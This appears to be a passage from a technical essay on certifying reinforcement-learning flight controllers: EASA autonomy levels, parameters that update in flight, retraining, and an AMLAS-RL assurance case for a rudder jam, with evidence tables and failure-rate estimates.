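Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos suggest that the requirements should depend on the application. They propose four levels for reinforcement learning in air transport, based on how critical the task is to safety and how much autonomy the software has. This is a sensible way to certify harmless applications without waiting until the hardest ones can be certified. It does little to ease the requirements for attitude control, which they rate as highly critical.

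EASA also grades autonomy. At its Level 2, the system acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it may act with little or no human intervention in real time. A fault can make the two levels harder to tell apart, because a pilot who can switch off the controller on a healthy aircraft can't safely do so if damage has left the aircraft flyable only with the controller's help. A hazard assessment should therefore rate the controller's autonomy as it would be after the fault, although nobody will have done this for an unlisted fault.

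### Controllers that change in flight

When a manufacturer changes approved software, engineers work out what the change could affect and repeat the relevant checks. A controller that updates its parameters 100 times a second produces 6,000 versions a minute. Only the original has been tested, and no regulator could recertify each new version.

One answer is to treat the parameters as part of the controller's state. A conventional controller with integral action also stores a number that changes throughout the flight. The regulator approves the rule that changes this number, so the controller doesn't need a new certificate each time the number changes. The regulator could likewise approve the learning rule, the starting parameters and hard limits on how far each parameter may move.

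The comparison is fair, but the learned parameters have far more influence. An integrator only adds to the command, whereas Garcia de Vinuesa Garcia's trainable layer can reverse it. Approval would therefore depend on the kind of proof described earlier, which has to cover every setting inside the limits.

Mechanics will normally repair the fault before the next flight, and parameters that suited a weak elevator could make the repaired aircraft oscillate. Starting each flight from the approved parameters would avoid this problem. Recording the parameter changes during flight would let investigators replay exactly what the controller had learned. At 100 updates a second, the 48 changing numbers in the earlier example would take up only about 70 megabytes per hour of flight.

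A policy that stays fixed in flight may still be retrained on the ground, for example to handle a new kind of fault found in service. A fix to conventional software might change 20 lines, and engineers could limit the new tests to whatever those lines affect. Retraining can change all 5,000 weights, so the policy may respond differently to faults it previously handled well. The team can repeat its simulations in a few days, but the flight-test evidence was collected with the old policy, and repeating those tests is slow and expensive.

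### An assurance case for a rudder jam

An assurance case sets out a safety claim, the smaller claims it depends on, and the evidence for each. It suits a learned controller because it doesn't require every behaviour to follow from a written requirement, and because missing evidence is easy to see.

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) describes AMLAS-RL, a method for building assurance cases. It adapts an earlier method, AMLAS, to reinforcement learning. Both methods have six stages, which in AMLAS are scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. The case below follows these stages, with the simulator in place of the data.

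The claim that the aircraft stays controllable after a rudder jam is too vague to test, so scoping must first make it specific. With the limits from the section on requirements, the claim becomes that if the rudder is jammed at any angle up to 15 degrees, at least 60% of aileron effectiveness is left and there is no other fault, the aircraft can fly EASA's list of manoeuvres and land. The learned policy flies the aircraft throughout.

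| Stage | Sub-claim | Evidence needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoping | The aircraft is physically able to do this | Trim and reachability calculations with the aircraft's own coefficients | Standard methods exist |
| Safety requirements | An aircraft that passes the manoeuvres can land safely | EASA's list and its limits for the first moments after a failure | EASA generally accepts the list |
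| Simulator | The simulator is accurate with the rudder held at an angle | Flights in which a pilot holds the rudder over | Obtainable on a healthy aircraft |
| Simulator | Whatever jams the rudder changes nothing else that matters | Records of real jams and the damage that came with them | None |
| Learning | Training reliably produces a policy that suits the requirement | A review of the reward, and results for every seed | Weak |
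| Verification | The frozen policy passes at every angle in the range | Thousands of simulated jams and a search for the worst | Mixed |
| Deployment | The policy behaves the same way on the real aircraft | Ground tests, then flights in which software holds the rudder still | Healthy aircraft only |

Routine flight tests can support the first simulator claim. Test pilots regularly hold the rudder over and use the ailerons to keep a steady heading, and a held rudder has the same aerodynamic effect as one jammed at the same angle. If the simulator predicts the sideslip and aileron angle in those flights, engineers have good grounds to trust it for a clean jam.

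The evidence on verification is mixed. Dally and van Kampen's fixed policy would not pass because of its large roll error, but the policy they trained with the rudder jammed did much better. So did Marquis and Farhood's policies, which received the angle of the stuck rudder. A team would therefore be wise to include jams in training and to give the policy a measurement of the rudder's position. The sub-claim remains unsettled because none of these studies included EASA's manoeuvres or a landing.

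Those tests are feasible. By the higher of the FAA's estimates, a control surface jams about once in a million flight hours. To stay within one catastrophe in a billion hours, the policy may lose the aircraft in no more than one jam in 1,000. About 3,000 simulated jams without a loss would show with 95% confidence that the policy meets this limit, as long as real jams resemble the simulated ones.

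NASA's F-15 flights provide a model for deployment. Software could freeze the rudder, with a safety pilot ready to release it. The Citation flights showed that a learned controller can work with real sensors and delays, but none of that aircraft's control surfaces had failed.

That leaves the sub-claim without evidence. A rudder may jam because a bearing has corroded, in which case the rest of the aircraft is probably sound, or because something struck the tail, bent the fin and started a hydraulic leak. The FAA's estimate covers how often jams occur, not what other damage comes with them. At one jam in a million flight hours, if 1% of jams came with damage that the policy could not handle, they would cause ten losses in a billion hours, ten times the limit. To show that the share is below one in 1,000, engineers would need records of about 3,000 real jams without a single such case, which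 would take 3 billion flight hours to collect.

The team could keep "no other fault" in the claim and state it openly as an assumption. The rest of the case would then hold, but only for clean jams, and the regulator would have to decide whether that is enough.

The aircraft can at least test the assumption in flight. On the illustrative figures used earlier, an aircraft with its rudder jammed at 15 degrees should settle at 12.5 degrees of sideslip. If the sideslip heads towards 25 degrees instead, the fin has probably lost about half its effect, and the software can warn the crew that the assurance case no longer applies. The check works only for damage that already affects how the aircraft flies, so it would miss a fin that is cracked but still holding its shape.
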